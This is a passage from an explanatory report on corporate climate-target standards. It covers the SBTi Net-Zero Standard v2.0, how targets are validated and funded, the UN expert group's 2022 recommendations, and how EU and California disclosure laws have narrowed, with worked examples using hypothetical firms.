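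Such a plan could easily become an excuse for delay, so the SBTi limits the schedule in one of two ways. Frostwick can agree to retire each boiler by the earliest of three dates: the end of the boiler's technical life, Frostwick's net-zero year, or the SBTi milestone for that kind of equipment. With this option, it must also confirm at the end of the cycle that it has stopped investing in new equipment with uncontrolled emissions. Alternatively, it can accept a carbon budget for the whole period. Either way, the plan must include the number of tonnes Frostwick will cut within five years.

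A company that uses the intensity or asset method must also set a long-term scope 1 target and publish its transition plan when it gets its targets approved. These extra conditions make sense because outsiders need to see the plan to judge a schedule of boiler replacements, whereas they can check a straight-line reduction without it. But the SBTi doesn't expect companies to publish detailed investment plans, because these are commercially sensitive, so outsiders may have to take some of the schedule on trust.

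Every company now needs a transition plan, whichever method it chooses. The plan must describe the actions that will meet the near-term targets, indicate what the company will do in the five years after that, and name outside conditions that could prevent the company from meeting its targets, such as a shortage of clean power. The company's board must approve the plan. Category A companies must publish it within 15 months after their targets are approved, or sooner if their method requires it. The SBTi checks that the plan contains the required parts but does not judge whether it would work.

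The rules for scope 3 give companies the most flexibility. Category A companies must cover each scope 3 category that makes up at least 5% of their scope 3 emissions, with some exceptions, such as employees' commuting. They can promise to reduce the tonnes emitted, promise to increase the share of their suppliers or customers that are moving towards net zero, or set separate targets for particular activities such as buying steel. Emma Watson, the SBTi's head of corporate standards, says the options vary because companies face different challenges (Watson (2026), in *Introducing the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*).

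### A net-zero standard without a compulsory net-zero target

Version 2.0 of the Corporate Net-Zero Standard makes net-zero targets optional. A company that sets one needs near-term and long-term targets for all three scopes and must neutralise any remaining emissions. Other companies need only five-year targets, plus a long-term scope 1 target if their method requires one.

The SBTi says in a footnote that it made the net-zero target optional to keep Version 2.0 consistent with the two rulebooks it replaces. These are the earlier net-zero standard and a separate set of criteria for companies that wanted only a near-term target.

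The numbers fit this explanation. Only about 2,500 of the SBTi's roughly 11,000 companies have used the net-zero standard to set net-zero targets, according to its website. Smaller companies can also set one by a simpler route, so the true share may be higher. Still, if the SBTi had made the target compulsory, many companies that already take part would have had to do more to join.

In their review for NewClimate Institute, *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, Hans and Mooldijk (2026) describe the same change as a shift of priority away from long-term targets. Their description and the SBTi's are both accurate, but Hans and Mooldijk compare version 2.0 with the old net-zero standard, which required a long-term target, while the SBTi compares it with both old rulebooks together.

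Critics in 2020 complained of companies that set a distant net-zero date and no earlier targets. The new standard allows the opposite, a near-term target without a net-zero pledge. The straight-line method still assumes an end point of 2050 at the latest when it calculates the cut for 2030, but the company doesn't have to promise publicly to reach that end point. It therefore avoids committing to the last and hardest cuts in scope 3 and to removing the emissions it can't cut. Hans and Mooldijk also note that the standard does not oblige a company to set another target after its first five-year one. A company with no net-zero target could therefore leave after one cycle without breaking a promise.

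### NewClimate's objection to flexibility

Hans and Mooldijk welcome much of version 2.0 and call it a mature framework that covers the main elements of credible target setting. They worry most that companies can meet it in too many ways.

Suppliers that are moving towards net zero might cut their emissions a great deal or very little. If Frostwick promises to cut its scope 3 emissions by 18% in five years, and a rival promises that 70% of its suppliers will be moving towards net zero by the same date, a buyer can't convert one promise into the other to tell which target is better. Hans and Mooldijk say they know of little empirical evidence that supplier targets work.

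They also point to a clause on the emissions from using a company's products, which for Frostwick means the power its refrigerators consume. A company can ask to leave these emissions out of its near-term targets if it shows that none of the usual options can reasonably apply. It must then set a long-term target for them, publish a plan with milestones and report on them every year, so the clause is less of a loophole than it might seem. Frostwick would probably not qualify anyway, because it can design more efficient refrigerators, but much depends on how strictly the SBTi interprets "reasonably".

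Hans and Mooldijk fear that, as a result, SBTi approval won't distinguish an ambitious target from one that only just passes. This would matter because, according to Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard version 2.0 published*, companies, investors and campaigners generally treat the standard as a benchmark for a credible net-zero commitment.

Their best evidence comes from the older rules. Under version 1.3, the SBTi approved the 2030 and 2050 targets of Shein, an ultra-fast fashion company, as consistent with 1.5°C. That put Shein in the same class as H&M Group, although Hans and Mooldijk see large differences in the integrity of the two companies' climate strategies. The example shows that approval was already a crude measure of a company's strategy before the SBTi added new options. No company has yet had a target approved under version 2.0, so the example can't show that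 the new rules will make approval less informative. The prediction still seems likely, because more kinds of target will now receive the same approval.

Hans and Mooldijk favour addressing the scope 3 problem with targets tied to particular changes in each industry, which for carmakers might include the share of electric cars in their sales. Such targets would make it easy to compare companies within an industry but would be useless for comparing a carmaker with a refrigerator maker. This suggests that no single set of rules can both fit each industry closely and make all companies comparable.

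### What a missed target does to the next one

Each cycle starts from the company's latest emissions, so missing one target changes the next. The SBTi calls the new base year "a continuation, not a reset". It says that a company with higher emissions at the end of one cycle will face steeper cuts in the next, a claim the arithmetic only partly supports.

Suppose a firm emits 1,000 tonnes in 2025 and, to keep the sums simple, must reach zero in 2050. It has 25 years, so it should cut its annual emissions by 40 tonnes each year and reach 800 tonnes in 2030. It makes only half of that cut and emits 900 tonnes in 2030.

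The firm now has 20 years to remove 900 tonnes, so its yearly cut rises from 40 tonnes to 45. If it keeps to the new line, it still reaches zero on time. But its total emissions are higher:

- On the original line, it would have emitted 12,500 tonnes between 2025 and 2050.
- After the miss, it emits 4,750 tonnes by 2030 and another 9,000 by 2050, which makes 13,750.

The new line reaches zero on the original end date, but total emissions are still 10% too high. To get back to 12,500 tonnes, the firm would have to cut about 52 tonnes a year from 2030 and reach zero early in 2047. That is about 7 tonnes a year more than the straight-line method requires.

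The percentage that the firm would announce doesn't show the miss either. The new line falls from 900 tonnes to 675 in 2035, a cut of 25%. If the firm had met its first target, the line would have fallen from 800 tonnes to 600, also a cut of 25%. To see the miss, readers would have to look at the tonnes, which companies must also report, or at a comparison with an earlier year, which version 2.0 permits but doesn't require.

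One miss of this size is fairly mild, but if the firm achieves only half of its target in every cycle until 2045, the required cuts become concentrated at the end.

| Year | Emissions (tonnes) | Yearly cut needed to reach zero in 2050 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 2030 | 900 | 45 |
| 2035 | 788 | 53 |
| 2040 | 656 | 66 |
| 2045 | 492 | 98 |

In 2045 the firm still has to cut almost half of its original emissions in five years, at more than twice the original pace. Even if it succeeds, it will have emitted about a third more than if it had followed the first line. It would have had a new, correctly calculated target in every cycle, and by the end it would look much like Latimer. The SBTi plans to set minimum progress criteria for companies that want new targets after their first cycle under version 2.0. How strict these are will determine whether a firm can keep falling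 behind and resetting its target for twenty years.

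## Who checks a company's target, and can the checker be trusted?

The SBTi writes the standard and owns SBTi Services, the company that decides whether each target meets it. The SBTi also takes in the fees that SBTi Services charges the companies it assesses. The arrangement has worked better than this apparent conflict of interest would suggest.

### One target's route to approval

Suppose Frostwick has yearly revenue of €600 million and wants approval for its plan to cut scope 1 and 2 emissions from 100,000 tonnes to 72,800 by 2030, and for a scope 3 target. *SBTの手続き* (Japan's Ministry of the Environment, 2026), a guide for Japanese companies, describes the approval procedure.

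Frostwick registers on an online portal and names at least one senior executive who will make the target part of the company's plans. SBTi Services decides whether the company is eligible and which fee band applies. This stage is private, and Frostwick can still withdraw.

Frostwick can then publicly commit to submit a target within 24 months, though this step is optional. The SBTi's *Target Dashboard*, a public database, lists each commitment with its deadline and gives a reason if the SBTi extends or removes the commitment.

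Frostwick submits the target by entering its base-year emissions, the wording of the target and answers about how it expects to meet it. It also signs a contract and pays a fee, which for a company of its size is $16,000 for a near-term target or $20,000 for a near-term and a net-zero target together. A company with revenue above €10 billion pays $34,000 for both, and the smallest firms pay $1,250 for a near-term target.

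A lead reviewer reads the submission alongside Frostwick's public reports, checks the emissions figures for gaps, compares the figures with those of similar companies, and tests the target against a published checklist. The reviewer also talks to Frostwick by phone or video. A second reviewer then goes through everything independently. If questions remain, Frostwick gets an interim report and can send corrections. Once the two reviewers agree on a recommendation, a manager or senior colleague approves or rejects the target. Cochrane (2026), who runs customer experience at SBTi Services, reports in *A beginner's guide to target validation* that the whole process took 47 days on average, less than half as long as in June 2024.

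A company whose target fails the SBTi's check gets feedback and can try again, according to the SBTi's *FAQs*. The SBTi's dashboard lists commitments and approved targets but not rejections, so outsiders can't use it to work out how often companies fail.

If Frostwick passes, it must let the SBTi publish the target within six months or go through validation again. The dashboard will show the target's full wording, the scopes it covers, the base year, the target year and the size of the cut, but not Frostwick's emissions in tonnes. The SBTi keeps commercially sensitive data confidential and argues that companies share more detail as a result. That's plausible, but anyone who doubts the approval has to look for those figures in Frostwick's own reports.

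### What approval leaves unchecked

When the SBTi validates Frostwick's target, it tests whether the target is steep enough and covers enough of the company's emissions to meet the standard. Validation doesn't show that anyone has checked Frostwick's emissions data or that Frostwick is cutting its emissions, though a customer might assume either.

Wrong data can make a weak target look strong. Suppose Frostwick's true scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2025 were 90,000 tonnes and it reported 100,000. Its target of 72,800 tonnes would look like a 27% cut but require a real cut of only 19%. A reviewer who compared Frostwick with other refrigerator makers might catch a wildly wrong figure, but probably not one that was 11% too high. Catching that error takes verification, in which an outside firm examines the company's records. Cochrane says that verification is optional before a company submits its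 target, and that SBTi Services doesn't do it.

Checking a target is separate from checking whether the company meets it, and for its first decade the SBTi left companies to report their own progress. SBTi Services can investigate an approved target after a complaint or in a random audit, but only to check whether the target still meets the criteria.

Version 2.0 of the standard adds a check on results. Companies must submit a progress assessment within 12 months after the target period ends, as the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* explains, and those in the stricter Category A need independent assurance of the data and calculations behind it. If Frostwick used version 2.0 for a 2030 target, its assessment would be due by the end of 2031. Nobody yet knows how strict these assessments will be.

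### Who pays the checker

Validation fees made up 24.6% of the SBTi's income in 2024, according to the SBTi's *How we are funded*. Another 72.8% was unrestricted core funding, and the rest paid for particular projects. Fees were larger relative to spending, because the charity took in much more than it spent. The Charity Commission for England and Wales's *Science Based Targets Initiative* page lists £5.59 million in trading income, which is roughly the fees, and £9.9 million in total spending, so the fees would have covered more than half of what the SBTi spent.

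A company would have little power to buy an easy decision from SBTi Services. Even the $34,000 that a very large company pays is only about half a percent of SBTi Services' fee income. *Governing Climate Credibility* (McGivern, Becker and colleagues, 2026), a review of five standard-setters by researchers at Oxford, suggests that fees from many companies may protect an organisation better than money from a few big donors. A company also can't shop around for a more lenient reviewer, as it might with auditors, because SBTi Services is the only body that grants this approval.

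The SBTi says that money from companies "has no influence on decisions surrounding their targets". I see no evidence that it has influenced individual decisions, although past funders include Amazon, Danone and the steelmaker ArcelorMittal.

The companies do share an interest in easier rules. If a standard drives away a tenth of them, the SBTi loses a tenth of its fees, however honest its reviewers are. Some companies had already walked away because of the steep cuts when the SBTi softened its formula in April 2026. The SBTi gave technical reasons for the change, which may fully explain it, but an organisation that lives partly on fees will always face the suspicion that it eased its rules to protect them.

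The SBTi used to both write the standard and check companies' targets against it. It then announced that it would separate the two jobs to guard against conflicts of interest, as Changemakr Asia's *Science Based Targets initiative unveils major revamp* reported. The SBTi's *Validation services* page now describes SBTi Services as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. The separation may well stop people who draft the rules from pressuring reviewers, but it does not remove the financial tie, since the standard-setting charity owns all of SBTi Services and counts the fees as part of its own income.

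SBTi Services has also started selling a *Readiness Assessment Service*, which compares a company's existing targets with version 2.0 and reports the steps the company would need to take. This is closer to a practice assessment than to consultancy, but the organisation selling it also checks companies' targets.

### The board's announcement on carbon credits

In April 2024 the SBTi's board of trustees announced that companies would be able to count "environmental attribute certificates" against their scope 3 emissions. The term covers carbon credits and certificates for things like clean electricity or low-emission steel. Oxford Net Zero (2024) quotes the board's statement that the SBTi "has decided to extend their use".

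Scope 3 makes up 900,000 of Frostwick's million tonnes of emissions. Depending on the limits, the company might have bought credits from a forest scheme instead of designing refrigerators that use less power, a substitution the SBTi's rules had been meant to prevent.

The way the board made the announcement was also a problem. *How It's Made* (Carrillo Pineda, 2024), written by the SBTi's chief technical officer and published that July, describes eight stages a standard must go through before the SBTi can release it. In the structure McGivern and colleagues describe, a Technical Council approves the standards and the board makes sure everyone has followed the procedure. Here the board had announced a conclusion before the procedure had run, and there was no separate body to object.

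*The strategic role of systemic transition intermediaries*, an academic case study of the controversy, traces it to the SBTi's need for both authority, which rests on science and careful procedure, and influence, which depends on companies choosing to take part. Credits bring the two into conflict because they would make taking part cheaper, but the science behind them is disputed.

Researchers from Oxford and Imperial College London responded by holding four workshops on what companies could do about scope 3 emissions (Agile Initiative, *Researchers input interdisciplinary insights into SBTi’s proposed update to Net Zero Standard*). The SBTi considered the question in its full revision process, which included expert working groups and two public consultations.

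Hans and Mooldijk list offsetting with carbon credits to achieve targets as "not allowed" in both the old and new standards. Companies may be able to use other certificates. If Frostwick has run out of ways to cut emissions in its own supply chain, for example, it may be able to buy a certificate that supports low-emission steel, even though the steel itself goes to another buyer. It must describe the purchase as a contribution to the wider system, not as a cut in its own emissions. Hans and Mooldijk warn that there is little evidence on how well such measures work, citing the SBTi's own review of the research, which found limited consensus.

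So the formal process did stop the most contested part of the board's plan, two years later. But the SBTi still has the weakness that the episode exposed. McGivern and colleagues found in 2026 that it had no separate body to oversee due process, whereas ISO and the Global Reporting Initiative, which writes standards for sustainability reports, both did. They suggest that all five organisations consider putting independent outsiders on such committees, perhaps as half the members. They also credit the SBTi with publishing the minutes of its Technical Council and expert groups, which lets outsiders follow some of the argument.

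The Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Governing climate credibility* (2026) discloses that the IKEA Foundation paid for that review, and the SBTi's funding page lists the foundation as a core funder. This overlap is a reason to discount the review's general praise more than its specific criticisms. Kristin Komives, the SBTi's chief integrity and partnerships officer, replied that the organisation valued the recommendations and had spent its three years of independence strengthening its governance.

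### What Shein's approval means

The SBTi may have been correct to approve Shein's targets, although NewClimate Institute cites the approval as a criticism of the scheme. Cochrane describes validation as confirming that targets meet the minimum requirements, so Shein could pass with a much weaker strategy than H&M's. This becomes a problem when customers treat validation as a ranking of companies.

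The dashboard sorts companies a little by giving each a temperature label, such as "1.5°C" or "well-below 2°C". But the label depends only on scope 1 and 2 targets, so for Frostwick it would cover a tenth of the company's emissions.

The choice of method can also favour some companies over others. The Danish household goods company &Tradition has an approved target to cut its scope 3 emissions per million kroner of value added by 55% by 2030. Value added is roughly a company's sales minus what it pays suppliers. If &Tradition's value added grew by half, it could meet the target by cutting its total scope 3 emissions by about a third. If value added rose to more than 2.2 times its starting level, total emissions could rise and the company could still meet the target. A company that is growing fast or can raise its prices would find such a target much easier to meet than one with flat sales.

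The SBTi says companies should not simply pick the target that is easiest to meet. But in the reviewers' checklist, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a reviewer presumably can't reject a target because the company chose the easiest one. The problem is smaller for a company's own emissions, since four out of five companies with approved targets have used the absolute method, which doesn't allow a company more emissions as it grows.

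NewClimate Institute (2025) objected to the wider choice of scope 3 targets during the consultation on version 2.0, but the SBTi kept it. Hans and Mooldijk now warn that the SBTi might become mainly a "mobilisation" initiative, which gets many companies to act, rather than a "leadership" initiative, which identifies the best ones. They add that companies can set targets under either the old or the new standard until the end of 2027, which could make targets even harder to compare.

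The SBTi's chair, Francesco Starace, responds in the foreword to the new standard (2026) that companies had set targets in good faith and then run into suppliers they couldn't control and technologies they couldn't yet buy. He argues that a standard that ignored those barriers would not serve the companies or the transition, and he calls the standard's integrity "non-negotiable". His argument is a fair defence of flexibility, but it doesn't answer the complaint about comparison, because the SBTi could allow several kinds of target and still grade them.

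WWF backed the new standard in a press release the day after it came out. Its director general, Kirsten Schuijt, called the SBTi "the gold standard for corporate climate target setting", but warned that adoption would not be straightforward. WWF knows the subject well but is hardly neutral, since it helped found the SBTi and took an active part in the revision. Manuel Pulgar-Vidal, the WWF climate lead who praises the standard in the press release, appears among the SBTi's trustees in Open Charities' *Science Based Targets Initiative* listing.

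### How validation reached 11,000 companies

The SBTi counted 9,764 companies with approved targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier, and the total had passed 11,000 by June 2026.

Part of the explanation is that every applicant reports its emissions in the same unit. A reviewer can assess a refrigerator maker and a food company in much the same way because the GHG Protocol already sets out how each should count its emissions. But the GHG Protocol has governance problems of its own. McGivern and colleagues report that Danny Cullenward resigned from its Independent Standards Board in June 2026, complaining that new working groups run jointly with ISO had confidential members and leaned heavily towards industry.

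Companies also want the label, or have customers who want it. A guide on Microsoft's website shows other companies how to apply. Some of this demand comes from the SBTi's own rules, because a company that promises to get its suppliers to set targets then has to persuade them. Stone's *SBTi: Number of firms with net zero goals triples in 18 months* covers a poll in which just over 90% of companies with approved targets reported benefits such as greater stakeholder confidence. Companies that have paid for approval are likely to speak well of it, but companies do continue to apply.

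Small firms have an easier route. They can choose from ready-made targets, and they need only promise to "measure and reduce" their scope 3 emissions, without setting a figure. This route must account for some of the growth in the number of firms with targets.

A checker can't validate a target without a method for judging it. The SBTi stopped validating carmakers' targets in March 2022 because it had no suitable way to handle the emissions from driving the cars they sell, and it resumed two years later when it had one. It has also paused validation for oil and gas producers until it has a standard for them, which it doesn't plan to begin scoping before 2027. Those companies can still publish targets, but SBTi Services won't assess whether they are good enough.

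## What did the UN expert group ask for in 2022, and which parts became law?

The SBTi can reject a weak target, but it has no power over a company that never submits one. By early 2022, thousands of companies, cities and regions had promised to reach net zero, and they could choose from a growing list of standards or follow none. On 31 March that year, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an expert group to work out what a credible pledge should contain.

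The group's terms of reference, printed at the back of *Integrity Matters*, give two reasons for creating it. The lack of agreed standards made it easy for companies to look greener than they were (greenwashing), and it risked discrediting the companies that were serious. Higham (2022), writing for the London School of Economics, adds a political reason. Fossil fuel lobbyists had outnumbered every other delegation at the previous year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

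Catherine McKenna, Canada's environment minister from 2015 to 2019, chaired the group. The other sixteen members included a board member of the insurer Allianz, a former governor of China's central bank, and Mary Nichols, a former chair of the agency that now runs California's emissions reporting scheme. The group worked for seven months and consulted more than 500 organisations.

The expert group's report was advice to the Secretary-General and had no legal force. The members served as individuals, and they endorsed its "general thrust" without necessarily agreeing on every recommendation. At the launch on 8 November 2022, Guterres called it a "how-to guide" to credible pledges, according to the United Nations' *Updates from the Expert Group*. He also asked chief executives and voluntary schemes to bring their rules into line with the report by the 2023 climate conference.

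### Targets that fall due soon and cover every tonne

The group wanted companies to set their first targets within a year of making a pledge. Targets should fall due in 2025, 2030 and 2035, and no short-term target should run for more than five years. This rule addresses delay by companies like Latimer, which planned to go on emitting a million tonnes a year until 2040 and would have reached three deadlines before making its first cut.

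The group also said that global emissions had to fall to half their 2020 level by 2030. That is a steeper cut than the 43% that roughly matched the SBTi's old formula. The 43% comes from all the pathways that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. The group used only those that also bring all greenhouse gases to net zero later this century and carry the least risk of overshooting. If Latimer adopted the global figure, it could emit 500,000 tonnes in 2030. Under version 2.0 of the SBTi's standard, which measures from 2025, it could emit 800,000.

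The group asked each company for a "fair share" of the global effort rather than a cut of exactly half, and Higham points out that it never fully explained how to work out that share. A software firm in California and a steelmaker in India could set very different targets and both claim to be doing their fair share, and the report contains no formula that an outsider could use to check their claims.

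Targets also had to be absolute. A company could add an intensity target where appropriate, but not in place of the absolute one. The steelmaker that met its intensity target while its total emissions rose would have missed any absolute target that required a cut.

The targets had to cover scopes 1, 2 and 3, with separate targets for gases such as methane if a company emitted a lot of them. Frostwick therefore couldn't leave out its 900,000 tonnes of scope 3 emissions, and a gas producer couldn't use a fall in carbon dioxide emissions to hide methane leaks. A company that lacked data from its suppliers had to say what estimates it was using or how it was getting the data.

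Under the group's recommendations, a company could call itself "net zero aligned" only if independently verified reports showed that it was meeting its interim targets. This is stricter than the SBTi's best-efforts basis, under which a company can miss a target and stay in the scheme. But nobody awards or withdraws the group's label, so a company that missed its target and kept using the label would risk little beyond bad publicity.

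### Credits and spending

The ban on counting carbon credits towards interim cuts stops companies from meeting a target by buying credits. The group worried that low credit prices and unclear rules were tempting companies to put off cuts. But it "strongly encouraged" any company that had met its interim target to buy high-quality credits for its remaining emissions.

Suppose Latimer's target for 2030 is 500,000 tonnes. If it emits 500,000 tonnes and buys 500,000 credits, it has done what the group asked, and it still reports emissions of 500,000 tonnes. If it emits 600,000 tonnes and buys 100,000 credits, it has missed the target.

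The credits themselves had to come from projects that would not have happened without the money from credits and whose effects would be permanent.

Even a steep target that excludes credits can be an empty promise if the company never budgets for it. In 2022 about a third of the largest listed companies had net-zero commitments, and only half of those showed how the targets fitted into their corporate strategy. The group therefore asked every company for a public transition plan, updated every five years, and an annual progress report. The plan had to show how the company's investment and research budgets matched its targets, describe how executives' pay depended on the results, and list the government policies the company was relying on.

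If Frostwick promised to cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions to 72,800 tonnes by 2030 but budgeted for two new gas boilers, a reader of the plan could spot the contradiction years before it appeared in the emissions figures. Under the SBTi's version 2.0, it could stay hidden because companies can keep their detailed investment plans private.

### Conduct as well as targets

A company can meet all its targets and still do a lot of harm. An oil producer might run its rigs on wind power, halve its own emissions on schedule, and still open a new field that will supply oil for thirty years. The group's rules would bar this company from claiming to be net zero because it is adding new fossil fuel supply. The group reasoned that the fossil fuel projects already built or planned would use up the remaining carbon budget.

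Under the expert group's detailed rules, businesses had to stop opening coal mines and exploring for oil and gas. They had to close coal power plants by 2030 in the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and by 2040 elsewhere. Banks had to immediately stop lending to any company planning new coal mines or coal power plants.

These rules are unusually easy to check, because finding out whether a company has opened a coal mine doesn't require a base year, a forecast of output or a wait until 2030. Higham thought the commitment to phasing out fossil fuels and the call for regulation were perhaps the report's two most significant innovations. But oil and gas producers would have to wind down their main business to comply, so few of them were likely to volunteer.

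The recommendation on lobbying also concerns conduct. A company might promise to cut its emissions while its trade association campaigns against laws that would force its competitors to do the same. The group told companies to lobby for climate policy, not against it, to disclose which associations they belonged to, and to press those associations to change, leaving if necessary. Outsiders can easily check the membership disclosures, but not what lobbyists say in private meetings.

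Two other recommendations have less to do with whether a company keeps its pledge. The group asked businesses with land-intensive supply chains to eliminate deforestation by 2025. It also called for much more investment in clean energy in developing countries, where it said capital could cost up to seven times as much as in rich ones.

### Reports that outsiders can compare

The group wanted companies to report their emissions, targets and progress against the same baseline each year, in a standard open format that fed into a public UN database. Readers could then compare a company's figures with those from the year before and with its competitors' figures. Without a fixed baseline, a company can report every year and still avoid scrutiny by changing what it measures.

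Companies also had to have an independent body verify their reported cuts. Verification could catch an inflated base-year figure, which target validation would probably miss. The group asked voluntary alliances to accept complaints from the public and to remove members that broke their commitments, after trying to bring them back into compliance. It noted that few alliances had a clear way of doing this.

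None of these rules applied to companies that had made no pledge. In 2022 that included two-thirds of the largest listed companies, and most privately owned and state-owned ones. If Frostwick spent heavily on cutting emissions and a rival didn't, the rival could undercut its prices. In its last recommendation, the group therefore asked governments to regulate pledges, plans and disclosure, starting with the biggest corporate emitters. It also proposed an international task force to stop countries from writing conflicting rules. Helena Viñes Fiestas, a member of the group, now chairs a Taskforce on Net Zero Policy.

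### What the 2024 review found

Guterres asked McKenna to check on progress two years later. The United Nations review, *The Hard Work is Now*, came out in November 2024 and relied mostly on figures from other organisations, including Net Zero Tracker.

Of the 2,000 largest listed companies, 1,145 had a net-zero target, up from 929 in June 2023. But no more than 5% of the 2,000 met all the basic criteria in *Integrity Matters*. Most of the failures were in the content of the targets rather than the way companies announced them. For example, a target might cover carbon dioxide but no other greenhouse gas, or scope 1 and 2 emissions but not scope 3.

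The review's other figures follow the same pattern:

- Almost one in three companies with targets had not published a plan for meeting them.
- Among companies that told CDP that they had a transition plan, 2% disclosed all 21 of the indicators CDP uses to judge whether a plan is credible.
- One company in twenty ruled out using carbon credits to meet its net-zero target.
- Of the companies that produce oil or gas, 3% had promised to phase out production completely.
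- Of more than 500 companies whose lobbying the research group InfluenceMap assesses, fewer than 10% were fully in line with the Paris climate goals and about a quarter were working against them.

Companies had improved on some measures. InfluenceMap counted 41 companies as leaders on climate lobbying in 2024, up from 27 a year earlier, and the number of companies reporting a transition plan to CDP had risen by 44% since 2022. The group may deserve little of the credit, since new disclosure laws were pushing companies in the same direction. McKenna concluded that "voluntary efforts are not sufficient".

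### No enforcement, and a heavy load for small firms

The most obvious objection to the 2022 report is that nobody had to obey it. The group accepted this, writing that verification and enforcement were difficult in voluntary schemes and that no international system existed for verifying net-zero pledges. It also asked companies for independent verification before it knew whether auditors had suitable standards for checking pledges and progress reports, and it called for a study of whether two existing standards would do.

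Higham raised the related problem that the Transition Pathway Initiative, one of the bodies the group named as a possible verifier, compares companies' targets with pathways to net zero but doesn't fully verify their emissions or plans. The initiative's research centre is at the LSE, where Higham also works, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the criticism.

The other objection is that the report asked too much of small firms. Many of its detailed rules apply to "all non-state actors". Read literally, they would require a twelve-person workshop that makes hinges for Frostwick to estimate its scope 3 emissions, write a transition plan and pay for a verifier. The group said it had written its recommendations mainly for large companies, financial institutions, cities and regions, and that smaller businesses would need help. It suggested that bigger companies provide some of that help, for instance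 with collecting data.

This is a reasonable answer, but exempting small firms wouldn't fully solve the problem. They make up about 90% of businesses worldwide and more than half of employment, and their emissions count toward their customers' scope 3 totals. Even if the hinge maker had no duties, Frostwick would still need its emissions data. Lawmakers in Europe and California later faced the same problem.

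### Europe's law grows narrower

Much of the optimism in the 2024 review came from two sets of laws, both of which have since shrunk in scope. The review projected that the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) would cover about 50,000 companies, and that California's new disclosure rules would affect about three-quarters of the thousand largest American companies.

The CSRD is a 2022 EU directive, which means each member state must write it into national law. It requires companies to publish regular reports on their environmental and social effects. It originally covered listed companies and large companies that met two of three tests. Eubelius, a Belgian law firm, lists these as a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million and 250 employees.

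In 2024 the EU adopted a second law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD), which requires very large companies to look for and address environmental and human rights harm in their supply chains. It also required them to adopt and carry out a climate transition plan. This requirement came closer than any other in these laws to what the UN group wanted, because companies would have had to act on their plans as well as describe them. According to the 2024 review, no other G20 member required companies both to adopt and disclose a plan compatible with the Paris Agreement.

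In 2025, however, the EU postponed some of the duties under both laws with what officials called a "stop-the-clock" directive, as A&O Shearman's *Omnibus I Directive Published In OJ* (2026) recounts. In February 2026 it adopted a larger package of amendments, *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), usually known as Omnibus I, which took effect on 18 March.

A company based in the EU now has to report under the CSRD only if it has both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to Linklaters (2026). If Frostwick is an EU company with €600 million in revenue and 900 employees, it was well above the old law's thresholds but has too few employees to be covered by the new one. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to write the change into national law.

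Omnibus I cut the CSDDD more deeply, removing the duty to adopt a transition plan and carry it out (King & Spalding, *Simplification of EU Sustainability Legislation*, 2026). *Corporate Environmental and Climate Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU* (Van den Berghe, Riccardi and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,907 very large companies that the law now covers. Companies under the CSRD must still report on their transition plans, so readers can learn whether a company has one, but the CSDDD no longer requires it.

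The official purpose was to simplify the rules and make the EU more competitive, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026). In July 2026 the European Commission also adopted simplified reporting standards and a voluntary standard for smaller companies, as EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026) reported. The simplified standards became law that September, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*. The voluntary standard is a sensible response to the hinge maker's problem, because a small supplier can report in one format instead of answering a different questionnaire from every customer.

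Campaigners attribute Omnibus I to corporate lobbying. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026) compared the meeting records of European lawmakers and officials with companies' lobbying positions. It found that the Commission had relied on a few closed-door consultations, in which large companies and those with links to American interests were over-represented. The paper comes from Transparency International EU, which campaigns against undue corporate influence, and meeting records can't prove that the law would otherwise have survived intact. The Commission maintains that it speaks with everyone, including workers and citizens. Any company that had a net-zero pledge and used those meetings to weaken the law did what the UN group had told companies not to do.

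### California's law goes to court

California became the first American state to require climate disclosures when its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills in 2023, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). SB 253 applies to American companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their scope 1 and 2 emissions every year from 2026, and were due to add scope 3 in 2027. SB 261 sets the revenue threshold at $500 million and requires companies to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change, with a penalty of up to $50,000 a year for not complying.

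The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in January 2024. They argued, among other things, that the laws violated the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak on a contentious subject. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce and one of the groups that sued, called the laws "untenable mandates and a dangerous precedent".

A district court refused to block either law in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended SB 261 while it considered the case, about six weeks before the first risk reports were due on 1 January 2026. It did not suspend SB 253. California had planned to collect the first emissions reports under that law on 10 August 2026 but postponed the deadline by three months (Johnson, 2026, *California delays emissions reporting deadline by 3 months*). According to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026),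 the detailed regulation took effect only on 12 October, about four weeks before the new deadline of 10 November.

The Ninth Circuit ruled on SB 253 on 9 November, the day before the reports were due. It separated the law's provisions on a company's own emissions from those on other parties' emissions.

Scope 1 and 2 reports are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors, so the judges treated them as commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than other speech, and let the requirement stand. They accepted that California had a substantial interest in informing investors and reducing emissions, and credited studies that found cuts of about 7% to 8% under compulsory scope 1 and 2 reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). That is a real effect for a law that only requires companies to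 publish their emissions, but it is far below the UN group's 50%.

The court found, however, that the scope 3 requirement would probably fail its strictest test, which it applied because these emissions come from other people's activities. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or rely on industry averages, and that the judges thought neither would be accurate enough. The state had also submitted no evidence that scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

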